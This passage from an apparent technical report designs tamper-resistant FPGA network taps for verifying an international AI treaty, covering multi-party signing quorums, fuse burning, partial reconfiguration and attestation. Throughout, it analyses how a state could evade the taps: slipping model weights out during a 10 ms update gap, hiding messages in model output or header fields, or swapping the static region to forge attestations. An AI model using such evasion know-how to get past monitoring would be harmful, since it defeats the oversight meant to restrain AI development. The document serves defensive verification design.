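3. The firmware hashes the owner's public key, which also comes with the bitstream, and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. An attacker therefore can't supply a different key.
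4. This root key normally signs a working key, and the working key signs the bitstream. The firmware checks both signatures. It also confirms that the owner allowed the working key to sign this kind of file and has not cancelled it since.
5. The firmware compares the file's version number with a counter in the fuses, and rejects the file if its number is lower.
6. The firmware checks the data against the signed hashes and loads it.

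The owner's signature covers only a short header at the start of each part of the file. The header contains the hash of a block of hashes that cover the data that follows, so the controller can check a large file piece by piece as it loads. If it had to check the whole file and then read it again, P could swap the contents of the memory chip between the two readings.

AMD's Versal chips work in much the same way. AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026) also describes a mode that replaces signatures with a secret AES key. Rival states should avoid that mode, since anyone who holds the key needed to check a file can also forge one.

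The Versal details below come from AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) and *Versal Adaptive SoC Authentication Certification Header* (2025). The Agilex 7 details come from Intel's 2023 guide and Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex Devices*.

| | AMD Versal | Altera Agilex 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature algorithms | RSA with 4,096-bit keys, or ECDSA with 384- or 521-bit keys | ECDSA, preferably with 384-bit keys |
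| Slots for root keys | 3 | 3 |
| Revoking a root key | Possible for two of the three; one more leaves the chip unable to start | Possible while another root key remains, but the order must carry a signature under the key being revoked |
| Revoking a working key | Up to 255 times | A separate set of cancellation numbers for each root key |
| Blocking old versions | Revoke the working key that signed them | Four version counters, each running from 0 to 63 |
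| Post-quantum signatures at boot | Not among the listed algorithms | No, although selected Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 chips offer them |

Microchip and Lattice also sell FPGAs with secure boot, but most are smaller and would suit a supporting role on the board better than the tap itself. AMD gives its full Versal security manual only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Altera restricts some of its documentation the same way. The approvers should settle who can read these documents before they choose a chip, because Q can't judge a boot process that only P's engineers may read about.

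### Why spare key slots don't create a quorum

If P, Q and R each burned a root key into one of the device's three slots, each of them could load any design alone. A Stratix 10 bitstream can carry up to four signature chains, and Intel explains that the controller skips any invalid chain and accepts the file if a single one passes. This lets an owner who is replacing a root key use one file on both old and new devices, but it does not provide joint control. Three slots would also be too few for five approvers.

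A chain of keys doesn't enforce joint approval either. On an Agilex 7, the chain can include up to three more keys between the root key and the file. If P held the root key, Q the next key and R the one after that, a file could carry signatures from all three. But the chain only delegates P's authority, so P could at any time sign a new working key for itself and leave out Q and R.

### Three ways to impose joint control

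The approvers could burn in the hash of a single public key and split the private key among themselves, so the chip would check signatures as it would for one ordinary owner. The threshold scheme would have to produce ECDSA or RSA signatures. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which neither chip in the table accepts. Threshold versions of both ECDSA and RSA exist, though threshold ECDSA is complicated because the signing formula divides by the secret nonce.

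This method can't enforce the rest of the manifest. The chip's loader can't check the list of 1,200 serial numbers or the expiry date. It also can't require different quorums for full changes and extensions. If the approvers burned in a second key for extensions, any three of them could use it to load new logic.

In a more flexible method, the chip first loads a small first-stage design that stays the same for years. This design reads the manifest, counts the approvers' signatures, applies the right quorum and only then loads the rest of the configuration as a partial bitstream. It can also record who signed and check ML-DSA signatures, even if the chip's own loader can't check them.

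Commercial loaders already do something similar for a single owner. wolfSSL's *Secure Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* describes a chain in which AMD's permanent boot code verifies the platform loader, which starts wolfBoot, and wolfBoot checks the application's signature and version number before running it. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The treaty's version would need new logic for five signers, and it would have to check each piece of the file during loading, as the chip's own controller does.

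The weak point is the key that authorizes the first-stage design. Anyone who could use that key could replace the counting design with one that accepts everything. The five approvers could split the key so that using it requires all of them. Any one of them could then destroy the key by deleting its share, so P could delete its own without relying on anyone else's promise.

Destroying the key would also make every bug in the first-stage design permanent. On an Agilex 7, it would stop the approvers from raising version counters or cancelling the manufacturer's old keys, because both require the owner's signature. It seems better to keep the key and require all five shares to use it. Collecting all five is slow, but the approvers should rarely need to use the key.

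The Agilex 7's loader also requires a chip-level signature on anything loaded later, whether or not the first-stage design has accepted it. Intel allows a separate root key that can sign only those later parts. All five approvers could hold copies of that key without weakening the quorum, as long as the loader can be reached only through the first-stage design.

The remaining method is built-in co-signing, the only one in which the chip itself requires two signatures. According to Intel's *AN 933*, the owner of a Stratix 10 can require both Intel's signature and its own on the controller's firmware. This stops the manufacturer from acting alone, but it doesn't force P and Q to agree on anything, because the rule doesn't cover the design that the firmware loads. A chipmaker could build a quorum for bitstreams into the permanent boot program, but that would require a new chip, and any mistake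 in the rule would last as long as the chip did.

| Method | What the parties have to trust | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature under one burned-in key | The chip's boot program and firmware, and the custody of the key shares | Read the manifest, apply a second quorum or name the signers |
| First-stage design that counts signatures | The same boot program and firmware, the counting design, and the custody of the key that could replace it | Survive the theft of that key |
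| Built-in co-signing of firmware | The chip's boot program, and that the manufacturer and the owner won't conspire | Control which design the chip loads |

The methods work best together. The first-stage design would enforce the treaty's quorums, a key split five ways would protect that design, and co-signing would protect the firmware that checks it.

### The manufacturer's remaining authority

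Every check after the first depends on firmware that the approvers did not write. Altera's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) states that Altera develops and signs the controller's firmware. A version that skipped the owner's signature check would let anyone load any configuration. If the manufacturer were in P's jurisdiction, P could order it, perhaps secretly, to produce such a version.

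Once the co-signing fuse was burned, that firmware would not run unless the approvers had also signed it. But they would be signing a compiled package. Intel's *Co-Signing SDM Firmware* tells owners to copy the package from the design software, sign it and put it back, and none of these steps involves source code. The approvers' signature would therefore determine which version could run without showing that it is safe. They could at least compare the package's hash with that of the package ordinary customers receive, which would reveal a version made specially for the treaty.

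The approvers also need a way to revoke firmware that the manufacturer signed in good faith. In an advisory for the Stratix 10, Altera recommends updating the firmware and cancelling the key numbers of all earlier versions, 0 to 6. Until the owner cancels them, the device still accepts the old firmware's signature, so an attacker can reinstall it. On an Agilex 7, the owner can cancel any of 32 Intel key numbers with a signed order. Under a treaty, the approvers would sign that order and P's staff would have to deliver it to the taps in P, so Q would want proof that they had delivered it.

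Nobody can revoke the permanent boot program or the circuits around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification that relies on features built into AI chips. It calls for open-source, thoroughly vetted hardware designs for secure boot, and for a way to check whether a scan of a finished chip matches its source design. Both are still research goals. It also advises requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same reasoning applies to a manufacturer whose firmware could shut down or blind 1,200 taps.

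For now, installing taps from two suppliers on each link would reduce the parties' dependence on one company, provided the suppliers used FPGAs from different manufacturers.

### Burning the fuses in front of witnesses

Whoever burns the fuses decides whose key the chip will obey, so neither P nor Q should do it alone. All five approvers could send teams to one workshop before anyone installs the taps. For each chip, the teams could follow this procedure:

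1. Each team computes the hash of the agreed public key on its own computer, and the teams compare results.
2. They read all the fuses and confirm that they are blank. Intel's programming tool writes each fuse's name and value to a text file.
3. They burn the key hashes, cut the power, restart the chip and read the fuses again.
4. They burn the protective settings, including the co-signing fuse, and read everything once more.
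5. They try to load an unsigned bitstream, one with too few approvers' signatures and one with an outdated version number. The chip should reject all three and accept a correct one.

The power cut matters because Intel's chips also have "virtual" fuses, which hold their values only while the power is on. A key hash stored there would look right until the first restart. One of the protective settings disables virtual fuses.

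The teams also have to account for all three key slots. The device needs only one valid signature chain to accept a configuration, so a second key that belonged only to P would let P bypass the quorum, and an empty slot might let P add such a key later. The teams could fill every slot with a jointly controlled key, using one for the first-stage design, one as a spare and one for the parts loaded later. They would need to keep the spare usable, because an Agilex 7 accepts an order to cancel a root key only while it is running a design signed under a different root key. The approvers also can't cancel a key they have lost, because the order must be signed with that key.

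In steps 2 to 4, the teams read the fuses through the manufacturer's firmware, so they rely on it to report the values correctly. Step 5 partly checks this, but sabotaged firmware could work correctly in the workshop and still accept a secret file later. At ten minutes a chip, 1,200 chips would take 200 hours, or five working weeks at one bench.

### Closing the test port

Engineers use a test port called JTAG to program a chip, read its fuses and look inside a running design. An open JTAG port on a tap would let a technician in P's data centre get around the first-stage design. Intel's fuses include settings that disable the port and block debugging of the built-in processor. For Stratix 10, Intel recommends making such settings in the bitstream where possible, because fuses are irreversible. A treaty device needs the fuses because they are irreversible, and because a setting in the bitstream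 can't take effect until the bitstream has loaded.

Closing the port stops inspectors from using it to read the fuses. Updates would still work, because signed orders to raise a counter or cancel a key can reach the controller through a connection inside the chip. Repairs would be harder, since nobody could diagnose a faulty tap in place.

The parties could instead allow the port to be used with permission. On an Agilex 7, the owner can authorize a debugging design for one chip and revoke the authorization later. A certificate for debugging the processor expires when the chip next loses power. But P would not want engineers inspecting a chip that still held its traffic, and Q would not want the tap to go back into service after the inspection. Closing the port permanently and replacing faulty taps is simpler.

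The manufacturer may have its own access to the device. Intel's list of fuses includes an "RMA counter", which usually refers to goods returned to the manufacturer. The approvers should find out what access the manufacturer has to a returned chip, and whether anyone can use it on a chip that never left the data centre.

Secure boot doesn't stop every physical attack either, as Petrie and Aarne point out. The controllers in Altera's chips can detect abnormal voltage, temperature and clock frequency, and respond by locking or wiping the chip. Intel leaves this response off by default and advises owners to test the settings, because the sensors vary from chip to chip. An overly sensitive setting could wipe taps during an ordinary power disturbance and leave gaps in Q's record.

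### Blocking old versions without getting stuck on a bad one

The version counter stops P from going back to version 6 and its port-number bug, but it also stops honest engineers from going back if version 7 turns out to be worse. Asokan and colleagues think a practical update system should support returning to the previous version after a failed update, which rollback protection prevents.

Raising the counter a week after the new version starts can satisfy most of both aims. The sample manifest lets version 7 start on 1 March and ends version 6 on 8 March. In that week the taps would run version 7 with the counter still at 6, so P could go back if links began to fail. On 8 March the approvers would have the counter raised. This order fits Intel's instructions, which require the owner to load the new version before raising the counter. The delay does leave the taps exposed to the old bug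 for another week.

If a serious fault appeared on 9 March, the approvers would need a version 8. It could contain version 6's logic under a new number, but it would need the same signatures as a full change. Signing such a version in advance would let P restore the bug, so any configuration kept in reserve should be stricter and have a higher version number.

Altera's chips can store a simple backup image, called the "factory" image, that loads when every newer image fails. If its version number is below the counter's value, the chip will reject it when the tap needs it. The owner could tie the backup to a separate counter that never rises, but then P could force the tap back to the old image by damaging the newer ones in the memory chip. The approvers should either update the backup with every release or make it an image P would not want to run, such as the slow fallback for expired versions.

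Fuse-based counters also run out. Each of the four on an Agilex 7 can increase 63 times, which is enough for a few dozen full changes in ten years but not for 120 monthly extensions as well. An extension should therefore change only the expiry date, not the version number.

### Expiry dates and a clock that P can't set

A tap needs the current date to enforce an expiry date. The boot checks listed above don't involve the date, so the first-stage design has to enforce expiry. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for their guarantee processor, but it is hard to provide in a building that P controls. P can change a clock on the circuit board, alter time signals from the network and erase a tap's own count by cutting the power.

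Signed time messages are a better source. After each start, the tap could send a fresh random number, and the approvers could return it with the current time and their signatures. P could not reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number. P could delay a reply, but the tap can measure how long it waited and ignore replies that take more than, say, a minute.

The tap could require at least three replies and use the latest time among them. P would then need three dishonest approvers to make the tap accept a time earlier than the true one, and any three approvers can extend a version anyway. If Q sent a date far in the future to make P's taps expire, P could leave out Q's reply and deliver the others.

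Between replies, the tap can count time with its own oscillator. An ordinary crystal drifts by a few seconds a day, which is harmless. But if P could slow the clock by 10%, a 30-day extension would last just over 33 days. A new time message every day would remove most of that extra time.

P and Q would have to generate the random number jointly, like the values in packet headers, so that it could not carry hidden messages out of P's data centre.

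The time messages can also announce updates. Asokan and colleagues describe The Update Framework (TUF), a system for software repositories in which one key regularly signs a statement naming the latest version, even when nothing has changed. If each time message named the latest version and the end date of the old one, P could hide version 7 from a tap only by blocking its time messages too. The tap could treat several days without a message as an expiry. Asokan and colleagues object that TUF needs direct contact between manufacturer and device, which is impractical for huge numbers of cheap devices. This is less of a problem for 1,200 taps at known addresses.

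Fuses could provide a backup when the messages stop. The Agilex 7 has a "pseudo time stamp" counter that goes up to 495. Intel intends it for keys that change periodically, but a tap might also use it to count weeks for about nine and a half years. The count would survive a power cut.

### Flaws that no update can fix

Researchers have found a flaw in the bitstream protection of some older FPGAs that the manufacturer could not patch in chips already in use. States in a treaty that runs for ten years or more should assume this could happen to their own chips. The approvers could not repair a faulty boot program by signing an update, so they would have to replace the hardware.

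They could make replacement easier from the start by putting each FPGA on a removable module, so that swapping it would not disturb the optical equipment. Spare modules should use a different chip family, since spares of the same model would have the same flaw. The approvers would have to keep a working design for the second family and review it with every full change, which could nearly double the work. But they could then begin replacing taps within weeks, rather than spending months adapting and checking the design for a new chip. The treaty should also specify how far Q may discount evidence from the affected taps until they are replaced.

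Quantum computers may make replacement necessary even if nobody finds a flaw. A first-stage design on an Agilex 7 could count ML-DSA signatures, but the chip would still check that design with ECDSA. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signature and replace the first-stage design without needing the approvers' signatures. Altera offers post-quantum boot as an option in selected Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 chips, but not in the Agilex 7. Unless the parties found a chip that was fast enough for the links and could check post-quantum signatures from the first step, they would have to plan from the outset to replace all 1,200 taps.

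## Changing part of the device while it keeps running

Most updates will be much smaller than a change of hardware. With partial reconfiguration, engineers can replace the logic in one area of an FPGA while the rest of the chip keeps working. The first-stage design already depends on this, because it has to keep running while it loads everything else. The approvers could later use the same technique to change how a tap sorts or counts traffic without stopping the hashing.

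### Static and reconfigurable regions

Engineers divide the chip into a static region, which stays fixed during operation, and one or more reconfigurable regions. A fixed set of wires crosses the edge of each reconfigurable region, and every module built for that region must use them. According to AMD's *Introduction* (2023) to the technique, the tools place and route the static design once and reuse the result in every later configuration. They then produce a partial bitstream for each module.

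The fixed wires limit what a later module can do. If the wires into a reporting region carry only packet lengths and connection numbers, a module loaded there has no direct access to packet contents. That protects P, but adding a report nobody foresaw may require a new static region.

A partial bitstream enters the chip through a configuration port. AMD's *Configuration Modes* (2022) describes one called ICAP, which circuits on the chip can use. A controller fetches the file from memory and feeds it to the port. If the controller is in the static region, it keeps running during the update. On AMD's newer Versal chips, AMD's firmware loads the file instead. According to AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange* (2026), the firmware isolates the target region and checks the file's authenticity and integrity before loading it.

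Cloud operators already use a similar arrangement. OpenCAPI's *Partial Reconfiguration (PR)* describes FPGA cards that replace a customer's logic while the card's link to the server stays up. A tap could follow these steps:

1. The static region copies the partial bitstream and its manifest into memory that P can't reach, then checks the signatures.
2. It disconnects the region's outputs and stops its clock, so that half-loaded logic can't affect anything else.
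3. The controller sends the stored copy to the configuration port.
4. The static region tests the new module with known packets, records the change in the log and reconnects the outputs.

### Who may change each region

The example's taps could have three reconfigurable regions.

| Part of the tap | What it does | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Static region | Runs the links, hashes packets, limits what leaves the tap, counts signatures, keeps the log and controls the configuration port | All five approvers, with the key they share, followed by a restart |
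| Warden region | Overwrites header fields that could hide a message | P, Q and two of R, S and T |
| Parser region | Finds where each packet's contents begin and which connection it belongs to | P, Q and two of R, S and T |
| Reporting region | Calculates agreed totals, such as traffic for each type of work | P, Q and two of R, S and T |
| Parameters | Set values such as packets per hash, within limits fixed in the static region | Any three of the five |

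The manifest for the port-number repair could then name the warden region instead of the whole device, and nobody could use those signatures to change the hashing.

It seems safer to require the full quorum for any bitstream, including one that replaces only the reporting module, and to make the categories that module counts a parameter. The parties might want to let any three approvers replace the module, since it only counts things, but a replacement would be new logic on the same chip as P's unencrypted traffic.

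Commercial chips divide signing authority more coarsely. Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Multi-Authority Support* describes how one owner can sign the static design of an Agilex 7 and another can sign the partial bitstreams loaded later. The tap's own logic would still have to apply the treaty's quorum to each region.

The signature counter has to be in the static region, where a partial update can't replace it. If the log were in a reconfigurable region, a new module could erase the record of its own installation. And if a replaceable module could reach the configuration port, it could load more logic without any signatures.

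The static region must also be the only route to that port. On AMD's chips, ICAP and the external loading pins can't be active together, so choosing ICAP closes the pins. Fuses can close the JTAG test port, which AMD's *Supported Boot Modes* (2023) lists as the only Versal boot interface without authentication. Some chips have other routes, such as a port that belongs to the chip's processor. An example design from Xilinx (2021), the FPGA maker that AMD later bought, loads its partial bitstreams through that port, even though it puts ICAP in an isolated module in the static region. The approvers would have to close that route or bring it under the same signature check.

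### Checking a partial bitstream

A signature on a file for the reporting region doesn't prove that the file changes only that region. If the file also changed the hashing logic, Q would lose the assurance that the tap records everything, and P might lose the limit on what the tap sends out.

Intel's software can check for this before anyone signs. The *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) describes a mask file that identifies the configuration bits that belong to a region. The software compares a submitted module with the mask and won't produce a bitstream if they are incompatible. Intel designed the check for a cloud company whose customers trust the company but not each other. Rival states have no company they all trust, so each approver should build the static design, generate its own mask and run the check itself. Intel also warns the platform's owner to accept only the intermediate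 file, not a finished bitstream. The check originally covered only Stratix 10 chips, and the *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2025) records its extension to the Agilex 7.

A file that passes that check may still end up in the wrong place. *FLARE* (Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) showed on a Pynq development board that a module could end up in another region and overwrite the logic there. AMD's manual says that a valid partial bitstream cannot go to the wrong part of the chip because the file contains its own addresses, but that depends on the file staying intact until it is inside the configuration memory. The tap should therefore read back its configuration after loading and compare it with the approved version. The danger is probably smaller for a tap than for the chips studied in *FLARE*, which were shared by strangers, because at least four approvers would have signed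 every module in a tap.

A correct module can also be loaded onto the wrong static design, for instance if one of the 1,200 taps missed the last full change. The device would then behave unpredictably, and neither side could rely on its output. Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Bitstream Compatibility Checking* explains that the firmware on the Stratix 10 and Agilex 7 checks compatibility by default. AMD's *Design Revision Checks* says that AMD's hardware makes no such check and advises designers to put an identifier at the front of each file for their own controller to read. In a treaty device, the manifest should contain the hash of the required static design, and the static region should reject the file if that hash doesn't match its own.

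Harmful combinations are harder to find, because each part may meet its own specification. For example, the static region might require at least 100 packets per hash but rely on the parser to identify packets. If a new parser splits each packet into 20 records and reports every record as a packet, each hash covers only five real packets. If each packet carries one token and nothing else unpredictable, the hashes no longer hide P's data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an attacker with one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of just under seven tokens within a month.

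Three modules with four approved versions each can be combined in 64 ways, and the approvers may have examined only a few. The manifest should therefore list the exact version for every region, and the tap should refuse all other combinations. AMD's *Simulation and Verification* says that engineers can test each complete configuration in the usual ways but cannot simulate the change from one to the next. If an update replaces both the parser and the reporting module, the tap will briefly hold a new parser and an old reporting module. It should let no traffic through until both new modules are in place.

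Regions on one chip are never completely separate. The static region's wires may cross a reconfigurable region, and all the regions share a power supply. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) reviews earlier work in which activity in one region caused errors in another or stopped the chip, and in which researchers obtained an encryption key that another region was using. Similar interference could make a tap produce wrong hashes, stop working or leak secrets.

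Xilinx's example shows how to combine partial reconfiguration with isolated modules. This separates the modules' wiring, but they still share a power supply. Reviewers can look for circuits that the specification doesn't call for, and the static region can monitor for abnormal voltage. The key that signs the tap's reports would be safer on a separate chip.

A bitstream can also be corrupted by accident. If a chip detects an error while loading a full bitstream, it never starts the faulty design. But AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* (2025) warns that a corrupt partial bitstream can become active, because the chip is already running. An optional setting, off by default, checks each small block, or frame, before loading it, and makes the file 4–5% larger. The approvers should turn it on, but because it uses a checksum, it protects against accidents and not sabotage.

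The chip's background scan for altered configuration memory may also miss changes made during an update. AMD's *XilSEM Operation During Partial Bitstream Loading* (2022) describes how Versal's scan stops during loading and then starts over. Some AMD chips recalculate the scan's reference value from the new configuration. An unwanted change made during loading could then become part of the reference, so a clean scan after an update would not prove that the chip holds the approved configuration.

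The same build can work on one chip and fail on another. Altera's *Why are there functional failures after partial reconfiguration* reports a defect in versions 23.2 to 25.1 of its design software, which cover about two years of releases. The defect made some Agilex chips malfunction after partial reconfiguration, depending on the chip and the design. Altera fixed it in version 25.1.1. Five approvers using the same faulty version could have obtained matching hashes, tested the file on a laboratory tap and still sent it to taps where it would fail. Every tap therefore needs its own test after an update.

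### The monitoring gap

While the parser region is loading, the tap can't locate the start of packet contents, so it can't hash them as agreed. Suppose the partial bitstream is 4 MB and the port accepts 400 MB/s. Loading then takes 10 milliseconds. A 100 Gb/s link carries 12.5 GB per second, so 125 MB can cross it during loading.

The 400 MB/s figure is the maximum for ICAP on AMD's older 7 Series. AMD gives 800 MB/s for UltraScale+ chips, or 500 MB/s when one port serves a chip made of several dies. AMD's *Configuration Switching Characteristics* (2025) lists a lower clock limit at reduced voltage, which cuts the maximum from 800 MB/s to 600 MB/s. Altera lists 500 MB/s for the Agilex 7's streaming interface, and the fastest interfaces on AMD's Versal chips reach 6.4 GB/s.

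| Port | Maximum speed | Time to load 4 MB | Data crossing a full 100 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7 Series, ICAP | 400 MB/s | 10 ms | 125 MB |
| AMD UltraScale+, ICAP, several dies | 500 MB/s | 8 ms | 100 MB |
| Altera Agilex 7, streaming interface | 500 MB/s | 8 ms | 100 MB |
| AMD UltraScale+, ICAP, low voltage | 600 MB/s | 6.7 ms | 83 MB |
| AMD UltraScale+, ICAP, normal voltage | 800 MB/s | 5 ms | 63 MB |
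| AMD Versal, fastest interfaces | 6.4 GB/s | 0.6 ms | 8 MB |

These times cover only the transfer. Testing the new module and reconnecting it would lengthen the gap.

A gap this short matters mainly because P knows when an update will take place and can have data ready to send. If all 600 taps in P let traffic through unrecorded for 10 ms each, up to 75 GB could leave the country's data centres in one update. Fourteen updates would be enough to send out a one-terabyte AI model. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record only random samples, because storing everything could fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, and losing 10 ms at a random moment would barely affect such a sample.

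Cankaya and colleagues describe a larger leak that exists even without an update. Repeated runs of an AI model can differ slightly, so an auditor has to tolerate small differences, which P could use to hide messages in the model's output. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, matching the 75 GB in around four hours. If better replay methods close that channel, an unrecorded update would become one of the easier ways to cheat. The parties can avoid the gap altogether in three ways.

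**Buffering.** The tap can store packets while the region loads and release them afterwards. It would need at least 125 MB of memory that can accept 12.5 GB a second, which usually requires extra memory chips on the board. Cankaya and colleagues assume a 10 ms buffer for removing timing signals, but that buffer may be in use when the update starts. The tap should hash packets as they leave the buffer, because P might otherwise alter them between the hash and the link. The backlog clears in another 10 ms if the link is at half capacity, but if the link is full, packets keep leaving 10 ms late until traffic falls.

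**Pausing the link.** The tap can block all traffic until the new module has passed its tests. It doesn't need a large buffer, because the computers at each end resend any lost data. Users would be unlikely to notice a 10 ms pause, since Cankaya and colleagues assume that a model takes about 30 ms to produce each token. P shouldn't choose exactly when the pause happens, because it could use the timing to send a message.

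**Running two devices in turn.** P can move traffic to a second tap, update the first while it is idle, and then switch back. This leaves plenty of time for testing, but a second tap on every link would require 1,200 more devices, and Q would have to check that the switch between them can't route traffic around both. If a data centre has spare capacity on its other links, P can instead move the traffic there and block the link until its tap is updated.

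Pausing looks best for small updates because it needs the least equipment and leaves the link closed if the update fails. Buffering makes sense only where even a brief interruption is unacceptable. Using devices in turn suits changes that need long tests.

### When to restart the whole device

If the link can pause, partial reconfiguration saves little time. A full configuration of 40 MB, read from flash memory at 62.5 MB/s, would load in about 0.64 seconds. Even with start-up checks and tests, the tap might be out of service for only a few minutes.

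A restart does more damage to open connections. The warden keeps a table of the port numbers it has replaced, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate takes about 200 bytes per connection. With 200,000 connections open, a restart would erase 40 MB of entries and break them all. P could avoid most of this damage by sending new connections over other links and waiting for the old ones to finish. AMD's *Segmented Configuration* describes another option on newer Versal chips, which can reload all their programmable logic while the processor and memory stay active. But anything a hostile design had left in that memory would survive the reload.

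Full reconfiguration is safer when a change affects the static region or the connections between regions. It is also safer after a failed partial load, because AMD considers a full reload the only completely safe recovery. The case for it is strongest when Q suspects that somebody has tampered with the tap. A partial update would then prove very little, because the suspect static region would itself check the signatures, load the file and report success.

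In a witnessed restart, inspectors from Q would watch P's staff cut the power, start the tap from the approved full bitstream and run the agreed tests before reopening the link. The restart clears the FPGA's configuration memory, but it can't repair a compromised boot program or an altered board. At 15 minutes a tap, witnessing restarts at all 600 sites in P would take 150 hours, not counting travel. The parties could save routine changes for one or two restarts a year and, in between, use partial updates for urgent repairs confined to one region.

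## Recording and proving which configuration was loaded, and when

A witnessed restart lets Q see what one tap loads on one day. For the rest of the year, Q has to rely on records. For example, Q might have a record that tap 417 in P ran version 7 from 1 March to 30 May. That record contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
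| The approvers authorized version 7 | The signed update manifest | A thief signed with stolen keys |
| Tap 417 loaded version 7 | The tap's signed answer to a fresh question, or a copy of its configuration memory | The part of the tap that answers is a fake |
| Tap 417 ran nothing else in between | An unbroken series of reports, a count of restarts, and a record of who touched the tap | P loaded another design between two reports and then put version 7 back |

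Chip makers separate the first two claims. Altera describes authentication as approving an image before the chip runs it, and attestation as a deployed system proving its identity. Neither covers the time between two checks. According to AMD's *UltraScale Architecture Configuration* (2023), an FPGA can be reprogrammed an unlimited number of times, and its own logic can start the process. An FPGA that passes checks on 1 March and 30 May could therefore have run any number of other designs in between.

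### How a tap answers a challenge

Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of which configuration it is running. It usually takes four steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The device measures its configuration, which means computing a hash of it.
3. The device signs the challenge and the measurement together, using a private key that never leaves it.
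4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the hash in the approved manifest.

Without the challenge, P could record one good answer and replay it every day. *ShEF* (2021), a design for rented cloud FPGAs, uses a signed random number for this reason. In *T-Edge* (2024), the attacker's bitstream contains the legitimate circuit and a malicious one beside it. A remote user would have trouble telling this bitstream from the honest one, but their hashes differ.

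In a treaty, Q shouldn't choose the challenge alone, because if Q's engineers had hidden a switch in the design, a particular 64-bit challenge could activate it. P and Q could generate the challenge jointly, the same way they generate the random values for packet headers.

The larger problem is in the second step. If the tap's static region computes the measurement and P has replaced that region, the replacement can store the hash of version 7 and sign it on request, producing a valid signature that doesn't prove which configuration is loaded.

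The usual remedy is for each stage of start-up to measure the next before handing over control. In *TNIC* (2025), a design for secure network cards, the manufacturer burns a secret key into each device. The firmware measures the controller program, creates a key pair for that program on that device, and uses the burned-in key to sign a certificate containing the measurement and the new public key. A different controller program would get a different key, and the certificate would reveal the change. AMD's *PLM Architecture* lists similar functions for second-generation Versal chips, whose firmware creates identity and attestation keys and extends measurement registers. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement, so later software can add to the history but can't erase it.

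In a tap, the manufacturer's firmware would measure the first-stage design, which would then measure each region it loads. Q would no longer depend on a static region's description of itself, but would depend on the manufacturer's firmware and on everyone who has handled the burned-in key. Anyone with a copy of that key could produce valid answers on an ordinary computer. *TNIC* assumes that the manufacturer, the system designer and the supplier of the circuit design trust one another, which rival states would not. Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) built an FPGA system with a flexible root of trust, whereas the root in Intel's SGX is always Intel. With such a system, the approvers could have each chip generate its own key while all five teams watch, and record only the public half.

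Commercial chips provide much of the technology needed. Intel's *Overview of the Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs* lists attestation through SPDM, an industry protocol for asking a device for its identity and measurements. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* shows that the controller on some Alveo accelerator cards answers measurement requests while the card is running. For its Agilex chips, Intel (2022) tells owners to make a reference file from the signed bitstream and then enrol each device, which creates its certificates. The approvers could enrol all 1,200 taps in the workshop where they burn the fuses, before P has custody of any.

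### What research designs check, and at what cost

SACHa (Vliegen et al., 2019) tried to make self-measurement trustworthy by having the verifier send a configuration that fills all of the chip outside the static part. The device then reads back its whole configuration memory, including the static part, and computes a keyed hash of it. A tampered static part would need a copy of the original to produce the correct hash, and the full chip would have no room to store one. That argument is weaker for a tap, which may have 125 MB of buffer memory on the same board where the copy could be kept. Filling the chip also interrupts the tap's work, so the method suits restarts better than daily checks.

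In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar test how the circuit behaves instead of hashing its configuration. The verifier picks a starting state and a sequence of inputs. A protected static partition applies them to the working design and reports the states the design passes through, its outputs and its timing. In simulation, the method detected all five kinds of modification they tried, including an extra state and extra logic.

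But the test inputs have to reach the altered part. A hidden switch triggered by one 64-bit value would escape this test for the same reason it escapes ordinary testing. The method also assumes that nobody can tamper with the static partition, which is the assumption Q most wants to avoid.

*Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues, 2025) combines attestation with a permanent record. A server first checks hashes of the attestation software and hardware on a network node. It then checks a hash of the encrypted bitstream, and only then sends the key the node needs to decrypt and load the file. The server writes every result, including failures, to a blockchain that only permitted members can use. The process took about 2% longer with quantum-resistant algorithms than with conventional ones.

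The node hashes the file before loading it and never measures what the chip holds afterwards, so the hash doesn't prove which configuration the chip is running. The infrastructure provider, which in a treaty would be P, also generates the node's signing key, so P could sign false answers and the blockchain would preserve them.

| Design | What it checks | Reported cost | Main weakness for a tap |
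|---|---|---|---|
| SACHa | The whole configuration memory | 8.9% more logic blocks and 9.6% more block memory, according to Usama and colleagues | Other memory on the board could hold an honest copy |
| Usama and colleagues | Behaviour on chosen inputs | 6.0% to 7.4% more logic blocks and no block memory, but 19% to 30% more power | Functions that the inputs don't trigger |
| Papalamprou and colleagues | The file, before loading | About 2% more time for quantum-resistant algorithms | Changes after the check |

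These prototypes ran on small boards or with simple designs, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the overhead on a 400 Gb/s tap. *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022) describes a design that attests both before and after a program runs. The second attestation covers the output data, which ties a result to the configuration that produced it. A tap could use the same method to tie each batch of traffic hashes to version 7.

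### Reading the configuration back

Readback copies the configuration out of a running chip. *FERIVer* (2025) describes the process on AMD's Zynq-7000 chips, where a controller supplies the address of a configuration frame and the chip returns the data stored there. Readback gives stronger evidence of what was loaded than a hash of the configuration file, because the data come from the memory that controls the circuit.

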